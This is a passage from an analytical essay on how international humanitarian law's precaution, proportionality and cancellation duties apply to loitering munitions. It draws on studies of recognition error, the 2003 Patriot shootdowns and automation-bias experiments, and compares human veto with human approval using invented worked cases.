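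In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, treat such errors as systematic. They ran one general-purpose classifier on 289 images of military vehicles taken from three videos from Ukraine. It identified the vehicle type correctly in 81% of the images from one video and 88% from another, but in only 45% from the third. The sample is small and the researchers had not trained the classifier for this task, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a purpose-built seeker would perform. The gap between the videos matters more, because a commander sends a munition to one place on one day, where accuracy may be well above or below the simple average of about 71%.

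Different detectors can share a weakness too. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026), Panev, Jeon and colleagues trained three types of vehicle detector on three sets of real aerial photographs, then tested all nine combinations on 5,453 artificial images of nine kinds of landscape. They scored each combination by average precision, which falls when a detector misses real objects or reports false ones. All nine scored lower on urban scenes than they did overall, and seven scored lower on industrial scenes.

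The simple model multiplies civilian density by a fixed false-match rate. But if recognition is worst in towns, both numbers may be higher there, and a rate measured in open country will understate the danger on both counts. Panev and colleagues improved the scores by up to 13 percentage points by adding a modest number of real photographs of the landscapes where recognition was weak. The weakness can therefore be partly corrected, but only if someone finds it before launch.

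The enemy can also change the numbers on purpose. An inflatable tank is not in itself a protected object, and a strike on one in an empty field wastes the munition without harming a civilian. But if the enemy puts the decoy beside a farmhouse, it draws the strike there. Camouflage can make a profile more dangerous to civilians even when the profile mistakes no more of them for targets. If camouflage halves the detection rate to 45%, the munition makes half as many true matches while the number of false ones stays the same, and the share of matches that are wrong in Case C rises to 36%.

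### Recognition outside the test conditions

The detection rate and the false-match rate both come from trials, and recent studies of aerial image recognition show that performance can fall sharply in unfamiliar conditions. These studies covered general recognition software, not munition seekers, and most of their scores combine missed objects with false alarms, so an adviser can't use their results in the formula. The results do indicate how far a trial result may be from performance in the field.

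Using a detector in a new place can make it much less accurate. Fang and colleagues trained four vehicle detectors on photographs of New Zealand and tested them on photographs of Utah at the same resolution. Utah's terrain is sandier and rockier, and more of its vehicles are off-road models. The detectors' average precision was at least 25.7 points lower than when they were trained on Utah photographs.

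*Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery* (2025) compares six detectors across three climate zones. Detectors trained in one zone and tested in another lost 36 to 56% of their score in two of the zones and 7 to 25% in the third. Training on two zones instead of one reduced the losses but did not remove them. In one pair of zones that the study examined more closely, scores fell mainly because detectors assigned objects to the wrong class, the type of error that could cause a lorry to be classified as a tank.

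Light and weather can matter even more. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors that search drone images for missing people. They set each detector's score threshold on clear images and kept it there, much as the user of a search-area weapon must fix the profile before launch. On one of their two image sets, simulated rain made the detectors miss at most 11% of the people they had found in clear images. In simulated light equivalent to a dim dusk, none of the three found anyone in either set. On 300 real night images, the detectors found 2 of 759 people.

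It was also hard to predict which conditions would be harmful. Simulated smoke and dust reduced image contrast by almost the same amount, yet one detector found 39% of the people in one condition and 6% in the other. Extra training on darkened images helped with simulated darkness but not with real night images.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani measured how often people were missed, not how often false matches occurred, and darkness might also reduce false matches. If it does not, a munition that can no longer detect tanks carries the same risk of a wrong strike as one that arrives after the tanks have left.

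Maven, an American military system that identifies objects for human analysts, has had similar trouble. According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times cites, Maven was right about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Newer software may do better, but users would need accuracy figures for similar weather to know.

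The software's confidence score is not a reliable warning of error. In 2021 an American general described an experimental Air Force target-recognition program that did well under ideal conditions but failed after a small change. It was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. A score of 0.93 for "tank" therefore does not mean that 93% of objects given that score are tanks. Fang and colleagues found that no single threshold was best across their data.

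Separate software can check whether incoming images differ from those used in training. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares several of these tools. Tools that examine images in batches generally detected changes better, but more slowly, than tools that check each image alone, which were only modestly effective. A commander therefore cannot assume that a munition will detect unfamiliar surroundings in time to abort a strike.

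An adviser who has only a trial result can repeat the calculation with less favourable rates. If the false-match rate in Case C is 5% instead of 1%, about 58% of the matches are wrong. Even a trial with no false matches among 300 independently chosen civilian vehicles would support only 95% confidence that the munition's false-match rate was below 1%, and only for traffic and conditions like those in the trial.

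## What precautions are owed before launch and during the search?

An estimate of the chance of a wrong strike does not tell a commander whether to launch, because the law sets no maximum error rate. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I instead lists what attackers must do to protect civilians. The ICRC regards these duties as customary law too:

1. Take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects during military operations.
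2. Do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives and that no other rule protects them.
3. Take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians.
4. Refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.
5. Cancel or suspend an attack once it is clear that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.
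6. Give effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.
7. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least.

The duties to verify targets, choose means carefully and refrain from disproportionate attacks fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The duty to cancel an attack has no specified holder, so it presumably binds anyone who can stop the attack, including a junior operator.

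Several of these duties require only what is "feasible". The ICRC, using a definition from the treaty rules on mines and incendiary weapons, considers a measure feasible if it is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking account of both humanitarian and military considerations. A commander need not delay an urgent attack to get complete information about the area, but cannot skip a reconnaissance flight just because it is inconvenient. Afina reports that some participants in UNIDIR's consultations thought autonomous weapons leave the law unchanged but affect which precautions count as feasible.

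The choice of weapon can make a precaution impossible. For example, nobody can stop a munition that has no radio link once it is in the air. The ICRC holds that its user cannot excuse this as infeasible if another available weapon or method would have allowed the precaution. A commander therefore has to consider which precautions are feasible before choosing the weapon. Otherwise an armed force could reduce its legal duties by buying weapons that are harder to control.

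### When does the attack begin?

Most of Article 57 regulates "attacks", which Article 49(1) defines as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. A rifle shot hits almost as soon as the soldier decides to fire, but a search-area weapon may strike hours after launch. The definition does not settle whether the attack begins at launch or at the strike, or how many attacks there are if one launch leads to several strikes.

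The ICRC treats each selection and strike as a separate attack, but holds that all of them begin at activation, mainly because people must make the legal assessments and activation is the last point when they can. It also points to a treaty on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine.

On one view, everything the weapon does after one activation is a single attack. On another, the attack begins only when the weapon selects an object. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, takes a position between these in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), grouping strikes into one attack if they are close enough together in time and space.

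The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024) illustrates the problem with the example of a commander who activates an autonomous weapon twice in a day. At noon it fires seven shots at a platoon of four tanks. At three o'clock it fires six shots at four tanks guarding a city's main routes. There are thirteen attacks if each shot counts as one, eight if each target does, and two if each activation does. Kwik's method gives five, presumably because the platoon stood together while the other four tanks were on separate roads.

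| Reading | Who verifies, and when | What the judgement covers |
|---|---|---|
| Each strike is an attack that begins at activation (ICRC) | The commander, before activation | Every strike that could follow |
| The whole mission is one attack | The commander, before activation | The mission's targets and civilian harm taken together |
| Strikes close in time and space form one attack (Kwik) | The commander, again for each new group of strikes | One group of strikes |
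| The attack begins when the weapon selects an object | An operator or the software, at selection | The object selected |

A single Harpy can carry out only one attack, so the dispute about it is over when that attack begins. The number of attacks matters for salvos and for weapons that can strike repeatedly.

Kwik argues that counting each shot as an attack would rule out autonomous weapons entirely, and that counting each activation as one would permit too much. The second point is persuasive because a commander could then enlarge an attack by programming a longer search. The first holds only if someone must make a new decision for every attack. The ICRC counts each strike as an attack, which is almost as narrow, but still allows some autonomous weapons because it lets the commander judge many possible strikes beforehand.

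If the attack begins when the weapon selects a target, the weapon could complete the verification itself, provided software is allowed to verify targets. If only a person may verify them, every strike needs an operator at that moment, and a munition searching alone is unlawful even in Case A, over open sea. The commander would still have duties at launch, because Article 57 also binds those who plan an attack. The duty of constant care applies to "military operations", so it covers the search on any of these readings.

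Activation is the most convincing starting point for an attack, because it sets the violence in motion and no further human act is necessary. This reason is simpler than the ICRC's argument for activation, which relies partly on the disputed premise that only people may make the legal assessments. According to Afina, many participants in UNIDIR's consultations also counted activation, launch and navigation as part of the "act of violence", though they reached no shared view on whether autonomy changes when an attack begins or ends.

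### How old may the information be?

The ICRC says attackers must verify targets using up-to-date information, and must keep collecting and analysing it until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. Sari holds that the duty to verify continues until someone or something has identified the object to be struck. Neither gives a time limit in minutes. Sari notes that SIPRI researchers left three questions open in 2021: how far in advance a commander may make the assessments, how long they remain valid after activation, and whether anyone must update them.

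A single time limit would be arbitrary because some facts change faster than others. The shape of a tank stays the same for years, its position may change in minutes, and the traffic around it changes all the time. For traffic, a planner can turn the age of the information into a distance:

*margin to check = speed of civilian traffic × (age of the last observation + flight time)*

Suppose a drone photographs the search box half an hour before launch, the munition searches for an hour, and tractors travel at 20 kilometres per hour. A tractor up to 30 kilometres outside the box when the photograph was taken could reach it before the search ends. In Case C, the 10-by-10-kilometre box and the land within 30 kilometres of it cover about 4,100 square kilometres, or 41 times the area of the box alone. No commander can watch every vehicle in such an area, but checking the main roads for large groups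 of people may be feasible. Over the evacuated front line of Case B, watching the few roads that lead back into the area might be enough.

Information about the tanks also becomes less reliable during the search. Suppose the commander is 80% sure at launch that the eight tanks of the earlier example are still in the box. If they are, the munition should recognise an average of 2.4 of them in the first 40 minutes, and the chance that it recognises none is e⁻²·⁴, or about 9%. If the munition is still searching after 40 minutes, the tanks have probably gone, because the chance that they are still there has fallen from 80% to 0.8 × 0.091 ÷ (0.8 × 0.091 + 0.2), or about 27%.

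The military reason for searching therefore weakens as the search goes on, but the danger to passing civilians does not decrease. A planner can calculate this before launch and set a timer to end the search at a sensible point, even on a munition without a communications link.

As the ICRC argues, the launch decision must cover every change the user could reasonably foresee between activation and the strike. If the plan made no allowance for a foreseeable change, the launch was defective from the start, even if the intelligence was only ten minutes old. If nobody could have foreseen the change, the launch remains lawful, and the issue becomes whether anyone learned of it in time to act. Courts judge attackers in a similar way. Sari recounts that the appeal judges in the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić asked what an attacker could reasonably have believed about the target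 from the information available.

### Choosing the weapon and warning civilians

The rule on the choice of means may oblige a commander to use a different weapon. The ICRC says this can happen if another weapon would let someone intervene before the strike or make a warning possible. The rule can also favour an autonomous weapon that its user can quickly deactivate over one that nobody can stop. A sensor-based fuse or a self-deactivation timer does not by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions, because the user may still have other feasible ways to reduce the danger.

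Afina lists questions a commander could ask at this stage: why the operation needs autonomy, whether a non-autonomous weapon would do as well or better, whether the target is valuable enough to justify the risk, and whether another time of day would be safer.

The choice under this rule depends on the expected harm of each available option, so human guidance counts only if it reduces that harm. If an operator could reach the tanks with a munition guided through a fibre-optic cable, that would often be the better choice. The search-area weapon might be better if the only alternative were an artillery barrage over the same roads.

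When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the duty to attack the one that endangers civilians least is hard to meet with a weapon that strikes the first match it finds. Suppose six of the eight tanks stand in open fields and two are parked beside a market. A pilot could pick a tank in the fields. The user of a search-area weapon can make the same choice only by excluding the market from the search area, and this works only if the tanks do not move.

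If the commander warns that a search for tanks is coming, their crews may drive away, and the law excuses attackers from giving a warning when circumstances do not permit it. A less specific warning may still be possible, such as telling civilians to stay off certain roads during certain hours. It has to give a time and a safe route, because simply ordering people to leave the district could put crowds on the roads during the search. Civilians who ignore the warning remain protected under the law.

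### Proportionality without a known time or place

The planner of an ordinary air strike usually knows which building the bomb will hit and can find out who lives nearby. The user of a search-area weapon has to predict the harm from a strike without knowing where or when it will happen or who will be nearby. A strike on a tank may harm no civilians if the tank is in a field, but kill twenty if it is beside a bus stop. The ICRC points out that the military advantage of destroying identical objects can also vary as the wider military situation changes.

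Sari points out that an attacker has to verify the target before weighing the harm, because the proportionality rule concerns harm from attacks on military objectives. If the attacker cannot complete verification at activation, they cannot complete the proportionality assessment then either. However, the rule covers harm that "may be expected" and advantage "anticipated", both of which are predictions. A commander can make a conditional judgement at launch that any tank the munition might find could be struck without excessive harm. The reliability of that judgement depends on the evidence about where tanks and civilians might be.

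A commander who deals with the uncertainty by averaging the harm across possible targets can end up authorising a strike that would be unlawful if someone chose it deliberately. Suppose seven tanks stand in empty fields and an eighth is beside a bus station, where a strike would kill 24 people. If the munition is equally likely to hit any of them, the expected harm is 24 ÷ 8, or three deaths. The commander might call three deaths proportionate to the destruction of a tank, but a pilot who could see the bus station would have to leave the eighth tank alone.

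The ICRC instead requires that every possible strike be proportionate. In effect, the commander has to judge the worst case across the whole area and search time, comparing the greatest foreseeable civilian harm with the smallest foreseeable military advantage, such as a strike on the least useful tank at the busiest crossroads. If that strike would be proportionate, any other foreseeable strike would be too, so the commander does not need to know which one will happen.

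A worst-case judgement can therefore satisfy the rule, but only if it considers the worst outcome that someone could reasonably foresee. A school bus could in theory break down beside any tank, so counting every conceivable event would rule out almost all attacks, including many with ordinary bombs. Case A and Case B can pass this test because few civilians are likely to be near the targets. Case C will usually fail because it is ordinary there for a tank and a full bus to be at the same junction. The commander could try to make the mission pass by choosing a smaller box that avoids towns and main roads, or a smaller warhead.

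At least ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, take a broader view, declaring that the relevant advantage is that of the attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for connected strikes, but insists that such an attack must be a finite event. If several munitions search for radars as part of one attack on an air-defence system, the commander may value each strike by its contribution to disabling the system, but may not count the whole system's value again for every radar. If the strikes are unconnected, each must be proportionate on its own.

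Better sensors could help assess the risk to civilians by detecting people near a target just before the strike. Afina reports that many states and experts nevertheless think a human commander should make the final assessment. A simple rule that stops the strike when the munition's camera detects people nearby would add a safeguard without replacing the commander's judgement.

### Does the duty to cancel require a radio link?

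The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies if it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful. Read narrowly, the duty only forbids people to ignore what they have learned. Armed forces have long used weapons that nobody can recall, such as artillery shells, and the lack of a recall does not by itself make them unlawful. But gunners still have a duty to stop firing when they learn that their target is a hospital, even though they cannot bring back the shells already in the air.

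On a broader reading, the duty requires an armed force to keep the ability to act on what it learns. The ICRC argues that instructions given before an attack cannot be sufficient precautions alone, because the duty to cancel continues during the attack. It therefore wants designers to ensure that users can monitor an autonomous weapon, intervene and deactivate it in time. The comparison with artillery is also weaker for long searches, because a shell lands within a minute or two, while far more can become apparent during a search that lasts one hour or nine hours.

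The ICRC does not require every weapon to have a link to its users. If users cannot intervene, it asks for a mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon, with a backup that deactivates it when it no longer serves its military purpose. That alternative would make little sense if Article 57 already banned every weapon without a link. American policy also accepts weapons that stop by themselves.

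Participants in UNIDIR's consultations proposed built-in fail-safes and ways for a commander to suspend an attack. These proposals are weak evidence of what the law already requires. UNIDIR's *The Interpretation and Application of International Humanitarian Law* found that public statements about protective measures often do not specify whether a legal rule requires them.

The narrow reading better describes the duty to cancel, but the rule on the choice of means can still require a link. If a linked weapon is available, is likely to work despite jamming and would reduce civilian harm, the commander needs a good military reason to use an unlinked one. A link adds little in Case A if the search is short and far from shipping lanes, but it adds much more in Case C, where traffic can change several times during a search.

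Having a communications link to the munition creates further duties. Constant care would mean little if nobody watched the incoming information, though Afina finds that the term's meaning remains unsettled. The user also has to decide before launch what the munition should do if jamming cuts the link. If the launch was lawful only because someone could intervene, the munition should stop searching when the link fails.

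### Case C: a refugee column enters the box

On the earlier figures, the launch in Case C would already be indiscriminate because ordinary traffic could be expected to cause false matches. To consider precautions separately, suppose engineers have improved the profile so that it almost never mistakes local cars, buses or lorries for tanks, but nobody has tested it on tractors towing trailers piled high with household goods. The munition starts searching at launch and destroys itself after an hour if it finds no target. A column of 50 such tractors is approaching at 20 kilometres per hour. These details and the times below are invented.

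| Time | Event | Commander without a link | Commander with a working link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes before launch | A drone photographs the eight tanks and normal traffic | Checks the roads outside the box as far as feasible | Does the same |
| Launch | The munition starts searching | Must already have allowed for every foreseeable change in the next hour | Has someone monitor the area and the munition |
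| 25 minutes after launch | Another drone sees the column 5 kilometres from the box | Holds back further munitions and tries to warn the column | Suspends the search or moves it away from the column |
| 40 minutes after launch | The column enters the box | Cannot stop the munition | Keeps the munition away or ends its flight |
| 60 minutes after launch | The search ends | Investigates any strike | Investigates any strike |

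At launch, the column was about 13 kilometres outside the box, so a commander who looked only at the box would have seen nothing unusual. If a drone was available to check the roads outside the box, not using it could breach the duty to verify. The commander should also have considered why people might be moving. If the search supported an offensive, refugees were foreseeable even though nobody had yet reported any.

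Without a link, the commander cannot use the news at minute 25 to stop the munition already in the air, and under the narrow reading, failing to stop it does not breach the duty to cancel. The commander may still have breached the duty to choose means carefully if a linked munition was available and would have worked. The news also changes what the commander may do next, because launching a second munition on the old plan would be a new decision, made with knowledge of the column.

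If the commander has a link to the munition, they should act well before minute 40. If the tractors stretch over 2 kilometres of road, the munition can fly past all of them in 72 seconds, which leaves an operator little time after the first match. If 2% of such tractors match the tank profile and the errors are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of the 50 will match. Even a correct match could lead to an unlawful strike, because a tank that has pulled over to let the column pass is a military objective, but there are families beside it.

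Suppose the munition hits a tractor at minute 45. On the ICRC's reading, the attack began at launch, so an investigator would ask what the commander should have foreseen at that point. If the attack began when the munition selected its target, the investigator would also have to ask whether software could lawfully verify that target. A commander who treats the whole mission as one attack might try to weigh the resulting deaths against the value of eight tanks, but this munition could have destroyed only one tank and in fact destroyed none.

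A shorter search would have avoided the column with a modest loss of military effectiveness. If the tanks were in the box throughout, a 35-minute search had an 88% chance of finding at least one, compared with 97% for the full hour. A commander who had reason to expect refugees would need to explain why raising the chance of finding a tank by nine percentage points justified the risk to them.

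## Is it enough that a human can watch and abort?

A data link lets someone try to stop a strike that the launch plan did not foresee, such as one on a refugee's tractor. The munition may need a person's approval before it strikes, or it may strike unless a person vetoes it. Both arrangements put a human at a screen, but if that person is distracted, confused or cut off and does not respond, the munition strikes only under the veto arrangement.

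### What a veto depends on

A supervisor can stop a wrong strike only if five conditions hold at the same moment:

1. A working link carries sensor data to the supervisor and commands back.
2. The picture is good enough to tell a lawful target from a false match.
3. There is time to look, decide and send the command.
4. The supervisor knows how the weapon tends to fail.
5. The supervisor has the authority to stop it.

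Jamming works best near the target, so the supervisor's link to the munition is least reliable when it is most needed. If the munition is designed to strike unless it receives a stop command, a supervisor who loses the link can no longer prevent the attack.

Even when the data link works, a supervisor may get too little information to judge a target. A Harpy with a data link but no camera could report only that something was transmitting in a listed band. In Case A, the anti-radar munition over open sea, a supervisor could not use that report to tell a warship from a merchant ship with an unusual radar. A camera helps, but software still controls where it points. An article in the online magazine War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which software filters out the alternatives and shows the commander a single "best" target. A supervisor who sees a close-up of one tank may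 not know that there is a bus stop just outside the frame, or that another tank is alone in a field.

The time a supervisor has to abort an attack depends on the munition's speed and its distance from the target. The munition in the earlier example flies at 100 kilometres per hour, so it reaches a vehicle 500 metres ahead in 18 seconds. In that time the supervisor has to notice the alert, study the image, decide and send the command. Any delay in the video leaves less time to do this.

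Supervisors also need to know what mistakes to look for. A supervisor who doesn't know that the software confuses a certain lorry with a tank has little reason to doubt the label "tank". In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for certification before the military awards a contract, to establish where a system can be trusted and when it is most likely to fail. Certification would help supervisors only if the results became part of operator training.

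An operator with an abort button can still lack the authority to use it. A junior operator may need a superior's permission, or may expect trouble for wasting an expensive munition. War on the Rocks argues that doctrine, command climate and evaluation criteria determine whether people treat exercising judgement as an obligation or a hindrance. The legal duty to cancel an unlawful attack gives operators a reason to press the button, but they may hesitate if their commanders reward speed.

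### One supervisor, many munitions

All five conditions become harder to meet when one person watches several munitions. Armed forces have a reason to want this, since it lets them launch more munitions than they have trained operators. Elbit's Legion-X already lets a user control several unmanned vehicles at once, according to the legal journal JUSTICE. Bode lists overseeing multiple networked systems among the demands that reduce the quality of human control.

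A planner can estimate how often two decisions will compete for the supervisor's attention. If N munitions each find r matches per hour and a decision takes t hours, then:

*chance of another match during a decision = 1 − e^(−(N − 1) × r × t)*

In Case C, where civilian traffic crosses the search box, each munition would find 4.6 matches per hour on the earlier invented figures. Suppose one person supervises several munitions, each searching a separate box like this one, and takes 18 seconds for each decision. The chance that another munition finds a match during a decision is about 9% with five munitions and about 35% with twenty.

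These figures assume that matches occur independently. If several munitions search the same area and a refugee column enters it, they may all find false matches within a minute, just when the supervisor's judgement matters most.

If each strike needs the operator's approval, a backlog keeps munitions circling, and they may lose real targets. If strikes go ahead unless the operator vetoes them, a backlog means that some happen without anyone having examined them. A designer could prevent such strikes by letting only one munition dive at a time, but the attack would be slower.

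### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failures of supervision in combat are Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in Iraq. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how they happened. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, later led the Army's efforts to improve Patriot operators' vigilance.

Patriot has a mode for each kind of supervision. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and misidentification is much more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

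The first aircraft Patriot shot down in 2003 was a British Tornado. Commanders then wanted a second look before each shot, so they had units put their launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing, but left the system in automatic mode. Later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but because the units below were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F-18.

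The director had the authority to stop the shot, but was working from false information and had little time. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that readying the launchers would fire a missile or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and an example of hindsight bias.

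Investigators and researchers disagree about the main cause of the shootdowns. Hawley blames naive trust in the automation and poor preparation of the crews. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) points to flaws in how the military buys systems and develops software. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Defense Science Board calling the identification problem "not exactly a surprise". The shootdowns therefore show that a human veto can fail, but it is unclear how much of the failure came from people trusting the machine.

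A 2003 Army briefing recommended operating Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley writes in *Controlling Armed Robots* that after 25 years of experience with the system, the Army was slowly backing away from fully automatic operation.

Patriot crews face incoming missiles, so hesitation can kill the people they are protecting. A loitering munition searching for tanks, by contrast, can often circle and look again, so much of the time pressure on its supervisor is a design choice. But long searches make it harder to stay alert. After the shootdowns, an Army general described the Patriot crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A nine-hour search for radars could be similar.

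### Do people trust the machine too much?

Automation bias is a tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice because it comes from a machine. Recent experiments with military participants have found less automation bias than many critics of military AI expected.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Each cadet classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail, with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds the cadet then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change the answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from an earlier nine-country survey by Horowitz and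 Kahn (2023).

In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. When the advice was wrong, cadets switched to it about 8% of the time and the public about 18% of the time, after adjusting for age, sex, knowledge of AI and other factors. The paper's headline rates of 3.9% and 9.0% are lower because they also count trials in which the advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1%. These rates probably exaggerate distrust, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and the cadet had no reason to change it. Under the study's design, cadets should have received AI advice about 524 times in the easier rounds, and the analysis covers nearly all of these, 516 trials.

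The result for wrong advice is encouraging but may not hold for a veto. The cadets made their own judgement before they heard the advice, whereas the supervisor of a munition usually sees the software's choice first. A cadet also had to change an answer to follow bad advice, while a supervisor with a veto follows it by doing nothing. Kahn and colleagues could not test failures to act. Their survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it also did not test the effect of waiting for hours.

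Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as thoroughly tested. That is sensible if the description is true. But Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A supervisor who has seen a munition choose correctly 99 times may check the hundredth choice less carefully.

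A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), consisted of two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and used a realistic copy of an AI system that supports military targeting, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports that participants approved strikes more readily on the word of a human intelligence officer than on the AI's. The gap was largest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

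This comparison shows which source people trusted more, not whether they would catch a wrong target. Closing the gap by approving more of the AI's recommendations is an improvement only if those recommendations are sound. The participants' reluctance when many civilians were at risk could still be useful in Case C, but the supervisor of a munition would have to see those civilians first, and a profile that recognises tanks does not show who is standing beside them.

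An Australian experiment comes closer to watching a target on video. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026), Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked 54 officer cadets to act as the gunner of a remote weapon 500 metres from a checkpoint. Each watched 12 clips of a person who approached or walked past friendly soldiers and then took out a weapon, a camera or a phone. Some clips had correct labels imitating an AI system's, some had wrong ones and some had none. Another 27 cadets watched darker, blurred versions.

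The labels had no significant effect in either group, though the second group was so small that a moderate effect could have gone undetected. Picture quality seemed to matter more, as the share of correct decisions fell from 77.6% with the clear clips to 69.4% with the blurred ones.

The most worrying result for supervision is how often cadets made the wrong decision about a person carrying a camera. For clear clips with a wrong label, the researchers estimate from their model that cadets decided correctly about 94% of the time when a person in military clothing carried a rifle, but 32% of the time when that person carried a camera. The cadets would therefore have shot the person with the camera about two times in three. The researchers suspect that the camera's unusual shape misled them. This kind of error has little to do with AI, so eliminating automation bias would not prevent it.

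People make similar mistakes in war. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. It is therefore risky to assume that a person watching over the link will reliably correct the software.

### Does routine use make control a formality?

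Bode argues that the way armed forces use automated weapons gradually lowers the standard of control. Designers automate more tasks to cope with faster threats, and the operator becomes a supervisor who has little to do until a decision is urgent. The operator then may have only seconds to respond, and understands less of what the system is doing. As armed forces keep using such systems, this reduced role comes to seem appropriate without anyone openly deciding that it is. Bode and Watts extend the argument to loitering munitions and warn that control over specific targeting decisions may become "more nominal than meaningful".

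Reports from Gaza seem to fit this argument. The Lieber Institute describes operators who often spent twenty seconds on each target generated by Israel's Lavender system. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, commanders made the crucial decision when they set those levels, and operators could do less to correct it when they reviewed each target.

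Bode's analysis of air defence draws on the downing of three airliners and the two Patriot shootdowns. Cases chosen because something went wrong can show how control fails, but not how often. In one of these cases, the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. Its Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected that output. Greater trust in the machine might have saved the passengers. Bode's broader point still holds, because people under pressure can wrongly reject a machine's output as well as wrongly trust it.

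Defenders of supervised weapons reply that better training, interfaces and defaults can keep human control meaningful. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from training, but cadets differ from the public in other ways, and Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved what caused the results.

The evidence on interfaces is mixed. More information changed decisions in the Israeli study. Kahn and colleagues, citing Romeo and Conti's 2025 review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, report that the most effective designs make users question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. An interface for a munition might therefore show the wider scene and have the supervisor identify the object before showing the software's label. This would resemble the West Point procedure, but it would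 also take up some of the few seconds available.

A default to abort requires less of the supervisor. The munition breaks off its dive unless someone approves the strike in time, so jamming, boredom and a crowded screen all lead to a missed target instead of an unexamined strike. The Patriot units improvised a version of this by putting their launchers on standby, but a single ambiguous order removed the safeguard from every launcher at once. A safer design would require a separate command for each strike, and that command would have no other purpose.

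Such measures could prevent control from becoming a formality, so the outcome Bode describes is not inevitable. But an armed force that relies on them should have to show that they work. It could insert false targets into long exercises without warning the operators, then count how many of the resulting strikes the operators stop. That count would be better evidence of human control than the presence of an operator.

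### Approval, veto or limits in advance

We can compare the arrangements in Case C using invented rates. Suppose the link works in 80% of attacks, the supervisor is watching the right screen in 90% of those, and there is enough time to act in 90% of the attacks that meet both conditions. Suppose also that the supervisor always recognises a real tank and recognises 75% of false matches as false, which is close to the Australian cadets' overall accuracy.

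A veto then stops about 49% of wrong strikes (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.75), and the other 51% go ahead. If the weapon instead needs approval to strike, a false match leads to a wrong strike only when the link works, the supervisor is attentive and has enough time, and the supervisor mistakenly approves. That happens for about 16% of false matches (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.25).

| Arrangement | False matches that lead to a strike | Recognised tanks that the munition attacks | Share of strikes that are wrong |
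|---|---|---|---|
| Case C, no supervision | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Case C, veto | 51% | 100% | 12% |
| Case C, approval | 16% | 65% | 6% |
| No link, but an evacuated area as in Case B | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |

Requiring approval protects civilians better than a veto here because no strike happens if the link fails or the operator's attention lapses. The military disadvantage is that about a third of the tanks escape, at least until the munition finds them again. More would escape under heavy jamming.

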